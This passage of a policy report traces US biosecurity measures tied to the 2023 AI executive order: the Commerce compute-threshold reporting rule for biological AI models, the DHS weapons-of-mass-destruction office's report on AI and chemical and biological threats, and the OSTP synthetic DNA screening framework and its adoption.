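On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It did not name the companies or say how many there were. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing what companies submit in such surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. BIS has not said publicly whether any developer of a biological model received the survey.

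The proposed rule of September 2024 would have turned this one-time request into a regular duty. According to the Federal Register notice, it would have worked like this:

- A developer that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one in the next six months, would notify BIS by email every quarter. Owners of very large computing clusters would do the same.
- BIS would then send questions on the topics in the order's own list, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them.
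- A developer with nothing new to report would have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

This design avoided the problem in the order's text for large general models. The size of the training run triggered the duty to report, so a developer would not have to decide whether its model met the definition before sending the first email. BIS also defined "company" to include universities and research centers, which would have mattered for biology, where academic groups build most of the models. The duty covered American citizens and organizations and people located in the United States, so it would not have reached the Chinese developers of xTrimoPGLM.

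BIS kept the order's four subjects for reporting test results. Biological weapons was the only CBRN subject among them. But BIS also reserved the right to ask about any national security risk, so it could have asked about tests for chemical or nuclear risks.

The proposal postponed reporting on biological models. BIS wrote that a "separate survey" would cover models trained on primarily biological sequence data above 10^23 operations, but it gave no date, list of questions or reason for the separation. The most obvious reason is that developers of general and biological models had little in common, and questions written for OpenAI or Google would have made little sense to a university genetics laboratory. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for general models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and estimated their total burden at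 5,000 hours a year.

The Defense Production Act may also have been an awkward basis for questioning biologists. To use it, BIS had to connect the reports to the defense industry. That was easy for general models, since manufacturers already put AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. For weapons risks, BIS argued that the government needed to know about dangerous capabilities to judge whether to invest in countermeasures. This argument could also cover a protein model, but BIS never explicitly applied it to one.

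It is unclear whether BIS ever sent the biological survey. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because BIS sends such surveys directly to companies and must keep the answers confidential. If EvolutionaryScale reported on ESM3, for example, the public would not necessarily know.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the 2023 order three months later. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act and two executive orders, including the 2023 order, as its authority. Commerce therefore kept its general power to survey AI developers, but the revocation ended the president's instruction to do so, along with the 10^23 threshold.

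### Does size measure biological risk?

A computing threshold has practical advantages that have little to do with biology. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. An official can check that figure against the chips the developer bought. Because large training runs are expensive, few developers have to report. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 review of 1,196 models released since September 2024, puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars. At that rate, a run of 10^23 would cost somewhat under a million, a lot for a university laboratory but affordable for a well-funded one.

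The case for the threshold also depends on bigger biological models being able to do more, and there is some evidence that they can. EvolutionaryScale tested different sizes of ESM3 on the difficult task of designing a protein in which a few specified amino acids, far apart along the chain, end up next to each other once the chain folds. Larger versions solved harder problems, and their lead became clearer after further training on feedback. xTrimoPGLM also beat Meta's smaller ESM2 on most standard benchmarks. However, EvolutionaryScale was testing its own product, and the tasks were ordinary protein engineering. The results show that size helps with biology in general, which is weaker evidence that it helps with weapons.

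Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the computation of the order's reporting threshold, but it was nearly useless for the kind of task that biosecurity specialists fear most. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) out of the training data because they planned to publish the model for anyone to download. In tests of whether the omission had worked, the model predicted these viruses' sequences poorly, and its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. When the researchers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous human viruses, the results were close to random.

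A model's training data can therefore matter more than the amount of computing used to train it, and the order's threshold did not distinguish between a genome collection that includes human viruses and one that doesn't. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task might get around the protection in Evo 2. Such training usually takes far less computing than the original run, and the BIS proposal would have counted each training run separately. Biologists often adapt existing models, and about one in five models in the 2026 review started from someone else's, most often ESM2.

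Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. It wrote in a review that computing "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for biological models, that the supply and quality of data seem to limit them more, and that computing might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The group's first analysis of the order had focused mostly on computing. The review contains no experiment that tests these judgments.

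Some of the most useful biological tools are fairly small. Evo 2 took about 150 times as much computing as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. AlphaFold therefore took around 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well under the threshold, although it has changed structural biology more than any model above the threshold. Epoch AI found the same pattern more widely, with the top protein language models using about ten times as much computing as the top specialized tools. A threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would also have covered dozens of harmless academic models.

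Developers can also shrink a model without losing much performance. According to the project page for *Evo 2*, a later version with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version and runs twice as fast. If that is correct, parameter count is a poor guide to ability even within one family of models.

The threshold did not count computing used after training. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write DNA in short pieces. At each step the model generated many candidates, two other models scored them, and the program kept the best. The finished sequence came predictably closer to the intended pattern as the program considered more candidates. The researchers used the pattern for a harmless purpose, writing short messages in Morse code. So a user with a lot of computing power can get more out of a model than one would expect from its training total.

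Even with the threshold at the right level, the reports would have contained little information. The order asked developers for the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, and very few developers of biological models run such tests. In the 2026 review, only 2.3 percent of models reported an evaluation related to misuse, and about two thirds of these were general language models such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard. The requirement to describe how a company protects its model weights would also have produced little information from developers of the many biological models whose weights are free to download. From those developers' reports, the government would mainly have learned that the model existed, which it could usually learn from the published paper.

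According to Epoch AI, little is known about the unpublished models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. A reporting requirement is the obvious way for a government to learn about them, and the amount of computing used in training is one of the few criteria an outsider can set in advance without knowing what a model does. This seems the best argument for the 10^23 threshold, though BIS did not make it in the September proposal.

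### Proposals for a different line

Critics of the threshold mostly agreed that biological models deserved attention but disputed which ones to single out. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argued that these models may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper, proposed two tests instead of one. The first would cover models trained with very large amounts of computing (for example, 10^26 operations) on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data. The second would cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely available. The example threshold is a thousand times higher than the order's, and every biological model in the table used less than a fortieth of it. Including structure data closes the gap that ESM3 exposed. The data test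 would matter more, since it would cover a small model trained on restricted pathogen data but not a large one like Evo 2. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which data are sensitive, which is harder to write into a rule than a number.

As far as is known, American lawmakers have not adopted the 10^23 threshold. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a broad set of data, and it sets no separate threshold for biological models. A developer training a genome model the size of Evo 2 in California today would not have to report it to the state under that law.

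## The Homeland Security report on AI and weapons threats, April to June 2024

Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess whether AI could help someone build a weapon, which a count of training operations cannot show. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) wrote a 24-page report that treated the danger as real but mostly still to come. Nearly all the report's recommendations were voluntary.

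### The office that wrote it

Kirstjen Nielsen, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the office in December 2017, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Creates Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2017). The office ordinarily supplied detection equipment and training to the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, airport security and the border agencies, and helped police in 15 large cities look for radioactive material. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran it, told the Washington AI Network podcast in July 2024 that the office did everything "left of boom", meaning before an attack. Callahan, a lawyer, had previously handled privacy and cybersecurity at Disney.

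The office nearly closed while its staff were working on the report. Congress had to renew its authority in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Congress then granted an extension. Callahan said the report demonstrated the office's value. The risk of closure gave the office a motive to make the threat sound large, but she also said that working on the report had left her less worried.

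### Who contributed, and what evidence they had

Callahan's staff spoke to all the major developers of large language models, foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then repeatedly circulated their findings among other federal agencies. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Energy Department and independent model evaluators also contributed. Georgia Tech's account of a September 2024 visit by Callahan also lists the White House science office as a contributor.

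The report was based on expert consultation. Callahan described conversations and rounds of review but mentioned no experiment in which the office tested a model or compared people working with and without one. Some developers had asked the office to examine their models, but her staff recommended that companies do their own red-teaming, with guidelines and benchmarks from the government.

A weakness of this approach was that much of the knowledge about what the models could do belonged to the companies selling them, and the office had no measurements of its own to check against their accounts. Expert opinion can identify ways AI might help an attacker, but it is much less useful for estimating how much AI would help, which was the question a president would most want answered.

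DHS sent the report to the White House in late April 2024 and announced it on 29 April, two days after the deadline. At first the department released only a fact sheet and excerpts. Callahan said in May that the president's advisers had recommended publishing the whole report, and it came out in June, on the 21st according to MeriTalk or the 24th according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

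### Chemistry and biology first

Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, Callahan said this was because information on chemistry and biology was widely available online, where developers could collect it to train their models, and because AI research in those fields was further along. Radiological and nuclear research is often kept on closed or classified networks, and the Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on it.

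She made clear that this ranking concerned timing. The office expected chemical and biological problems sooner, but did not claim that they would be worse. She told the journalist Scott Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that any weapon of mass destruction is "low probability, but high impact".

### Which models, and what still stood in the way

The office thought publicly available AI tools could help malicious people learn what chemical and biological weapons consist of and how to develop and deliver them, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It singled out large language models, biological design tools, and foundation models built for biology or chemistry. MeriTalk also mentions chemical retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a molecule to possible ways to make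 it. The Commerce Department's lower reporting threshold did not cover these chemical tools.

Callahan told Nover that the report only briefly discussed open models, which anyone can download, and that she cared more about the data a model had learned from. Axios' *DHS* (2024) nevertheless connected the report to the dispute over open models, in which many national security officials wanted tighter control and many researchers and startups wanted access.

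An attacker still faced several obstacles, including unreliable models. Axios reports that the office found high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data in some of the chemical and biological models. The office expected further development to improve their accuracy, but AI experts told Axios that some errors might be hard to fix because they come from the way the models work.

An attacker also still needed a laboratory. Callahan told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on one's shoulder, and that its help was mostly digital. She estimated that the risk of a digital design becoming something physical was three to five years away, and expected that step to remain difficult even then. The office saw "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet, as a possible shortcut because they could let someone make parts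 of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously.

Callahan hoped to exploit these obstacles through what she called "pathway defeat". An attacker has to go through several stages to get from an idea to a working weapon, and the government could try to stop the attack at any of them. For example, a chatbot could refuse a question at the first stage, or a laboratory could check its customers at a later one.

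Callahan said on the podcast that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and that the office wanted standards in place before that changed. She still held this view in September, when Georgia Tech reported that AI was not advanced enough to help an average person build such a weapon. The official language could easily mislead a reader on this point. In the sentence that Bloomberg Government quoted, the office wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by improving attackers' ability to plan and carry out attacks. Barr (2024) reported this for ABC News under a headline without the "may", *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*.

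Later assessments were less reassuring. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank study written after the release of Evo 2 in February 2025, cites evaluations that found models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop and acquire biological weapons. Those evaluations concern information and step-by-step guidance, so they cast more doubt on the office's judgement about what chatbots can explain than on its judgement about laboratory work.

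### Gaps in the rules

The office found that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with AI to increase the risk of dangerous research outcomes, both accidental and deliberate. Callahan gave the example of a well-meaning researcher who accidentally creates something harmful.

The clearest gap Callahan herself identified was in chemical security. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had required high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. Their legal authority expired in 2023 after Senator Paul blocked its renewal, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Callahan told Nover it "would be great" to have the standards back.

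FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the absence of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research as one of the office's main concerns, along with the scattering of responsibility for AI across agencies. Callahan thought the scattering had an advantage, since officials could use export controls, reviews of foreign investment, privacy law or intellectual property law. She suggested using copyright against a person who used protected material to create a threat, but it would be of limited use because it covers the wording of a scientific paper and leaves the facts free for anyone to use.

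The companies all interpreted their voluntary commitments differently. Some had hired chemists and biologists to examine their models, while others used their ordinary safety and security teams. Callahan said they wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

### Uses for defence

The office also had to consider how AI could counter these weapons. It proposed tools to trace a chemical or biological attack to its source, monitor compliance with international weapons agreements and detect signs that an attack is being prepared. It also suggested using AI in disease surveillance and diagnostics. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) also lists designing and testing protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies.

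Some of this was already under way. DHS used AI to help screen passengers and cargo, and Callahan's office was using it to refine the algorithms in its detectors and to search public information for signs of a biological threat.

### What it recommended

Biden had invited proposals for regulation or oversight. The table matches the office's main recommendations to the parts of his request.

| Recommendation | Part of the president's request | Form |
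|---|---|---|
| Criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that AI could train on | Training | Federal guidance |
| "Granular release practices" for source code and model weights | Publication | Guidance, with government support |
| Protection of model weights against theft and leaks | Deployment | Voluntary security measures and staff training |
| Stricter access to high-risk databases and design tools, and more oversight of access to remote laboratories | Use | Identity checks on customers, with no new law requested |
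| Test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" | Safety evaluations | Federal standard for developers to adopt |
| A common framework for outside testing before release and hazard reports afterwards | Safety evaluations | Extension of the companies' voluntary commitments |
| Training in weapons threats for red-teamers who pass background checks or hold clearances | Safety evaluations | Voluntary |
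| "Safe harbor" for people who report dangers | None | Possibly a new regulation |
| An official in each biological laboratory to watch the step from digital design to physical product | None | Voluntary |
| Common rules on what AI-related weapons information to classify | None | Work inside government |
| AI risks in the national biodefense plan and three security memoranda | None | Work inside government |

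The office responded to every part of the president's request without asking Congress for new powers. Callahan told Nover that it sought no new authorities or regulations "in the first instance". She said this was partly because Biden and Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, regarded regulation as reactive and likely to address problems that had already passed. She preferred to work with developers on standards first, then enforce existing laws where they applied, and go to Congress only if gaps remained.

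The main exception was safe harbor, which was meant to encourage laboratory workers or salespeople to report anything that looked wrong, and to protect anyone who reported a new threat they had created by accident. Callahan said a promise not to prosecute such people might need a regulation, because it would affect their civil and criminal liability.

Several proposals depended on a decision that the office left to others. Withholding pathogen data from public databases, for instance, requires deciding which sequences are too dangerous to publish. The office recommended developing criteria but did not supply them, and HHS had struggled with a similar question in its DNA screening guidance since 2010. FedScoop wrote that it was not immediately clear what the proposed thresholds for dangerous answers would entail. The phrase "granular release practices" presumably means releasing some parts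 of a model and restricting others, but it gave developers little guidance.

### Reception, and the argument over voluntary rules

Officials and former officials interviewed about the report disagreed mostly about emphasis. Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, told ABC News that technical and logistical hurdles made it unclear how far governments or groups seeking such weapons would use AI. He expected it to help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture, especially for nuclear weapons. That was close to the office's own view. John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at DHS, was more alarmed, saying that terrorists could use AI to obtain instructions for weapons and to choose targets, and that the authorities still relied on methods designed for older threats.

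Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, pointed out that the plan relied on commitments that nobody was judging. Callahan answered by drawing on her experience of online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies agreed to police themselves to avoid legislation. Each firm applied the rules differently, which led to a "race to the bottom" in which firms could claim to comply without really doing so. She concluded that AI developers needed detailed common standards early, before bad habits set in.

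Her example can also support the opposite conclusion. By her own account, the advertising scheme lacked both real enforcement and precise standards, and better guidance would have fixed only the standards. Callahan replied that breaking a public commitment might carry legal consequences, possibly including civil penalties, but she did not name a case or say which agency would act. Her argument is strongest for companies that wanted to comply but lacked expertise, as she believed the large developers did. The commitments offer little protection against a developer that never made them.

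### What became of the recommendations

DHS told Nextgov that the recommendations were not enforceable and that CWMD would "explore how to operationalize" them through existing federal groups and efforts led by the White House. In July 2024 Callahan said her office was working on an implementation plan. She expected most of the advice to reach companies through the new AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department, which had just hired staff to work on chemical and biological risks. The institute could turn the knowledge of government specialists into unclassified guidance that developers could use without receiving instructions for making a weapon.

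This route left the main proposals on testing with an agency that DHS did not control. The institute later published guidance on misuse, and the Energy Department used its own experts to test models for nuclear risks. It is hard to tell how much the DHS report influenced either agency, because Biden had separately ordered both to work on testing.

No rule had been based on the report when the order was revoked in January 2025, but the revocation removed the White House council that had been pressing agencies to carry out the order's tasks. There is no public sign that DHS afterwards pursued the report's proposals on cloud laboratories, specialist databases or safe harbor. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, a summary of the office's year, lists 1,020 operations, engagements, trainings and exercises in 48 states and territories, and none of the programs in it concerns the risks of AI models.

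In 2025 the Trump administration proposed phasing out the remaining chemical security inspectors, who had enforced the old standards that Callahan wanted restored. The proposal would also phase out voluntary programs such as ChemLock, which helps businesses secure their chemicals. The cut would affect 224 positions and $40 million, according to Federal News Network.

Defensive uses fared better, although nothing directly connects the later work to the 2024 report. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of the DHS science directorate named biosurveillance, the detection of biological and related threats, as one of their three main priorities. The directorate was considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It had also opened a competition worth up to $999,990 for algorithms that can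 detect signs of a biological threat in genetic material collected from the environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* (2026).

### The end of the office

Talking Points Memo reported that DOGE, the cost-cutting team Trump created in January 2025, was about to close CWMD, which then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The office stayed open through the year, but the administration proposed eliminating it in its budget requests for both 2026 and 2027.

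Congress moved the office's programs to other parts of DHS in the department's spending act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 30 April 2026. These programs received about $374 million, compared with the office's $409 million the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. FEMA, the disaster agency, received the largest share, about $217 million for training, biological detection and support to cities. Customs and Border Protection took over the large radiation detectors, and the science directorate took over the research. The analysts who assessed CBRN risks and the national biosurveillance center moved to the Office of the Secretary.

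Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of these transfers sensible. Border officers already operate the radiation detectors, for example, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. He worried more about the loss of an assistant secretary, because a civil-service coordinator with much less influence inside the department would now oversee the scattered programs.

That loss matters more than the budget for advice on AI. Callahan's staff needed access to the heads of AI companies and the attention of other agencies, and a coordinator has less power to get either. The arrangement may also change again, because the administration's 2027 request would move the policy and risk work to a new office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. When Coyle wrote in May 2026, Congress had not yet rewritten the law establishing the existing office, which still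 called for an assistant secretary to lead it.

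## The screening framework for synthetic DNA, April 2024 to May 2025

The Department of Homeland Security could offer AI developers little except advice. OSTP had more influence over DNA sellers, because scientists with federal grants buy much of what those companies make. OSTP issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. The 2023 order had told OSTP only to "encourage" providers to screen their orders, but the same order made the framework a purchasing rule for anyone with federal life-science funding.

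### How encouragement became a purchasing rule

According to Epstein and colleagues, a fast-track committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy among federal agencies, produced the framework. The committee could not give orders to DNA companies, and most of the framework's sentences addressed to them use "should". The obligation came from the order's funding condition, section 4.4(b)(iii).

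OSTP (2024) listed six things that a provider should do to adhere to the framework. Each funding agency then had to use its own legal powers to require, in its grants and contracts, that recipients buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that adhered, so the binding duty fell on the buyer. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that a provider could in theory ignore the framework, but would lose access to a significant part of the American market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, although there are no official figures.

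OSTP's definition of "provider" included commercial DNA makers, cloud labs, contract research companies, automated centers called biofoundries, and university core facilities, which make DNA for researchers on campus. It excluded a scientist who made some DNA for a collaborator. Providers that sold through resellers had to ensure that the resellers followed the framework too.

An agency head could make exceptions for health or national security reasons, one case at a time and after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

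### What a DNA seller had to do

A provider had to attest that it followed the framework, either on a public website or in a statement to both the federally funded customer and the funding agency. In September 2024 OSTP revised the framework to require that the attestation name a contact person, be signed by someone with the authority to answer for the company, and be updated by 1 January each year. The provider also had to promise to tell federally funded customers and agencies within 72 hours if it stopped complying, according to *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran a website about the framework.

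The government drafted a standard form, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) submitted for clearance on OSTP's behalf. The form lists screening practices, and the signatory vouches for them "to the best of my knowledge". It has spaces for contact details and a signature, but not for test results or the name of the screening software. Companies could use their own wording instead of the form's.

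The provider also had to screen each order for sequences of concern. It could use commercial software, an open-source tool or its own program, and it had to apply NIST's technical standards where they existed.

If an order contained a sequence of concern, the provider had to confirm that the customer worked for a legitimate institution and had a real need for the DNA, and that the institution had legal standing and a reason to use it. The provider also had to ask whether the customer would pass the DNA on and, if so, check the final recipient. The ordering system needed a way for customers to declare a sequence of concern. OSTP clarified in September that providers had to establish the identity of every customer, including those whose orders raised no concern.

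Each provider had to decide in advance when it would refuse an order, and had to report refused orders to the relevant authorities, including an FBI field office "where appropriate." OSTP encouraged providers to report suspected export violations to BIS.

Providers had to keep their screening records for at least three years, including the reasons for accepting a customer whose order the software had flagged.

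Finally, providers had to protect their customers' identities and unpublished designs. A company that maintained a database of harmful sequences from unregulated organisms also had to secure it, since it could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

### The duties of synthesizer makers

A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without sending its sequences to a provider, so the manufacturer's main chance to check the buyer is at the sale. Manufacturers therefore had to verify every buyer, while providers had to verify only customers whose orders raised concern. Manufacturers also had to confirm that the buyer's institution would help keep the machine from people who might misuse it, and to track the machine if it changed owners.

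Some synthesizers work only with chemicals from the company that made them. OSTP told manufacturers to sell these chemicals only to legitimate customers, including when the customer had bought the machine before the framework existed. Manufacturers could therefore influence the use of older machines that they had sold without these checks.

Manufacturers did not have to build sequence screening into the machines until 13 October 2026. The draft attestation form for manufacturers accordingly omits it.

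### What counted as a sequence of concern

OSTP adopted the "best match" method and the two official lists from the health department's guidance. A sequence was of concern if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence.

The provider had to apply the test to every stretch of 200 letters in the order. Three letters of DNA encode one amino acid, so each stretch encodes 66 complete amino acids. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, software had to check six possible protein translations of double-stranded DNA, because a cell could start reading at any of three positions on either strand. Orders shorter than 200 letters were exempt from this screening.

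The September revision added another exception, for "exempted sequences". Some genes of regulated bacteria and fungi carry out basic tasks that every cell needs. Such a gene does nothing to cause disease, but it might match only the regulated organism and so count as a sequence of concern. Providers could skip the legitimacy check for these genes, but not for any sequence from a regulated virus.

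OSTP presented its framework as a way to reduce the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology, but the framework's best-match screening method could still miss newly designed proteins. OSTP left this problem to later updates, saying that an interagency group would consider advances every two years, including better prediction of what unknown sequences do.

OSTP scheduled stricter rules for 13 October 2026, three years after the health department's guidance.

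| | First stage | Planned from 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch to screen | 200 letters (66 amino acids) | 50 letters (16 amino acids) |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated pathogens and toxins | The same, plus efforts to cover other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Several orders from one customer | No duty to examine them together | Methods to detect pieces that could form a sequence of concern |
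| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on the buyer | Checks on the buyer, and screening by the machine before it makes a sequence |

OSTP was less firm about the expanded definition than about the shorter window. Its definitions state that from October 2026 a sequence of concern "will include" harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. But the section on providers' duties only tells them to "make efforts" to screen for these, so a company with an incomplete list of such sequences could probably still have attested to compliance.

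The framework also did not list the additional sequences, but it gave three considerations for choosing them: the scientific evidence that a sequence causes harm, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it. The second could be awkward to apply, because publishing a list would make its sequences better known. In its *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025), the biology research consortium EBRC was still urging the government to expand the definition within 18 months and to fund NIST to work on it with companies.

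### One order from request to delivery

Suppose a microbiologist at a state university received an Energy Department grant in January 2025 to develop a test for a crop disease caused by a bacterium on the federal select agent list. In the last days of April, she needs a 1,200-letter piece of the bacterium's DNA to confirm that her test recognizes it.

A researcher whose grant falls under the framework has to buy synthetic DNA from a company that has attested to following it. She looks for the attestation on the company's website or asks the company to send one. If she shares the grant with a smaller college, the college has to do the same for its own purchases.

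She then uploads the sequence, enters her name, institution and address, and ticks a box to declare that the order contains a sequence of concern. The company's software checks every stretch of 200 letters and the protein fragments that each stretch could encode. If it moves along one letter at a time, it checks 1,001 overlapping stretches. If she had ordered a gene from a harmless yeast, the software would find no match to a regulated agent, and the company would make the DNA.

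In this case, several stretches match the regulated bacterium and no other organism, and the company cannot exempt the gene. An employee of the company reviews the order, confirms that the microbiologist works at the university and that the university does biological research, then asks what the DNA is for and whether anyone else will receive it. If the microbiologist plans to send half of it to a company that makes test kits, the employee has to check that company too.

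Johns Hopkins' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists warning signs that could stop the sale, such as a home delivery address, a request for misleading labels, an offer to pay more than the normal price, or a proposed use that does not fit the buyer's job. None of these applies to the microbiologist, so the company makes the DNA, ships it to her laboratory and keeps a record of the decision for at least three years. If the company could not resolve its doubts, it would refuse the order and consider calling the FBI.

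The Energy Department never sees the order for synthetic DNA. Its grant officer may receive the company's attestation, but not if the company has already posted it online.

### A six-month delay and the agencies' notices

The agencies had until 26 October 2024 to impose the funding condition. An early version of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers* told researchers to expect the requirements on or after that date. OSTP's September revision gave federally funded researchers and institutions a grace period until April 2025. The center's updated guide, *Customers* (2025), gives the new starting date as 26 April 2025 and notes that the condition would also apply to research that American agencies fund abroad.

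The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter published on 22 November 2024 for the officials who award its grants, contains a paragraph to insert in new life-science awards. The paragraph requires recipients to buy from companies that attest to the framework and to pass the same condition on to everyone they share the grant with. The department wanted this in place within 30 days for DNA of 200 letters or more, four months before OSTP's grace period ended, and by 13 October 2026 for DNA of 50 letters or more.

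The department's wording for grants was broader than these instructions. It sets no minimum length, so read literally, it required grant holders to buy even the shortest strands from an attesting company. It also omits OSTP's limit to purchases containing a sequence of concern. The broader wording is easier to follow, since a buyer often cannot tell whether an order contains such a sequence until somebody has screened it.

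On the same day, the Department of Energy issued a similar letter for its contracts, including those under which outside organizations run its national laboratories. New contracts had to include a standard clause, and officials had 30 days to start negotiating changes to existing ones. Brookhaven National Laboratory has published contract terms that include the clause.

Johns Hopkins' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Biden administration reported that the funding agencies had met the order's requirement, and cites public documents from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department as confirmation. It also tells researchers funded by the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the Agriculture Department to expect the condition, but cites no notice from any of those agencies. It warns that agencies might treat existing grants differently from new applications.

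Trump had revoked the executive order before the grace period ended, but the framework remained on the health department's website. On 5 May 2025, nine days after buyers were due to comply, he directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

### How many companies attested

The government expected about 60 providers and synthesizer makers to sign the self-attestation form each year, according to the CDC's *Workplan Templates for Self-Attestation Statement Template for the Framework for Nucleic Acid* (2024), the paperwork supporting the draft form. An undated copy of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* includes only five companies: BioMatik, Gene Universal, Sierra Biosystems and Twist Bioscience in the United States, and metabion in Germany. The center did not verify their statements or claim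 that the list was complete.

At least four other companies published attestations that are missing from that copy: Eurofins Genomics, its sister company Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, Molecular Assemblies and Bio-Synthesis. That brings the known total to nine, less than a sixth of the number the government expected. The true total may be much higher, because companies could send their statements privately to customers and agencies.

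The statements also varied. Twist Bioscience (2024) dated its attestation 16 October 2024 and listed the practices it followed, including certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Molecular Assemblies published a short paragraph and promised to update it "promptly" if anything changed. Blue Heron promised to update its statement "as soon as possible", although the revised framework required notice within 72 hours.

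An attestation shows only that a company claimed to comply. The agencies have not published figures on how many buyers checked for attestations, or how many orders providers flagged or refused because of the framework. The closest evidence comes from Kane and Parker's interviews with providers, published in 2024 and cited in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*. They found that most providers followed the industry consortium's protocol but differed substantially in how sensitive their screening was, how they handled short strands and how they reported to law enforcement. The interviews took place before the purchasing rule took effect, so they cannot show whether the framework improved screening.

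### Signatures instead of tests

The order asked for "verifiable" screening, but OSTP accepted companies' own attestations. The government budgeted to read them but not to test them. In its paperwork, the CDC allowed ten minutes for each of ten agencies to review each form, at a total cost of $4,881 a year.

In July 2025 *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for independent organizations to assess companies' screening. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* warned of "largely performative" compliance, in which people sign attestations and file emails while the underlying hazards remain.

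Self-attestation was reasonable as a temporary measure because independent testing needs an agreed test, and none existed in April 2024. NIST was only beginning its work on standards, and the order had separately told Homeland Security to develop stress tests. A signed statement was also an improvement on the health department's guidance, which a company could follow or ignore without telling anyone. OSTP said it would explore independent audits for later versions. But the framework set no date for replacing self-attestation and no penalty for a false statement, and the stricter rules planned for October 2026 did not include audits.

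### Buyers without federal money

The rule did not cover private companies, foundations or individuals spending their own money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States takes place without federal funds.

The effect on these buyers depended on whether providers would screen all customers. A provider that has paid for screening software and trained reviewers has little reason to exempt private customers, and most of the large American providers already screened under the consortium's protocol. But the framework did not clearly require providers to screen everyone. OSTP told them to take the six actions for "such procurement", meaning purchases with federal life-science money, so a provider could arguably adhere while screening only those orders. The draft attestation form has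 no such limit, and a provider that signed it would be claiming to screen its orders in general.

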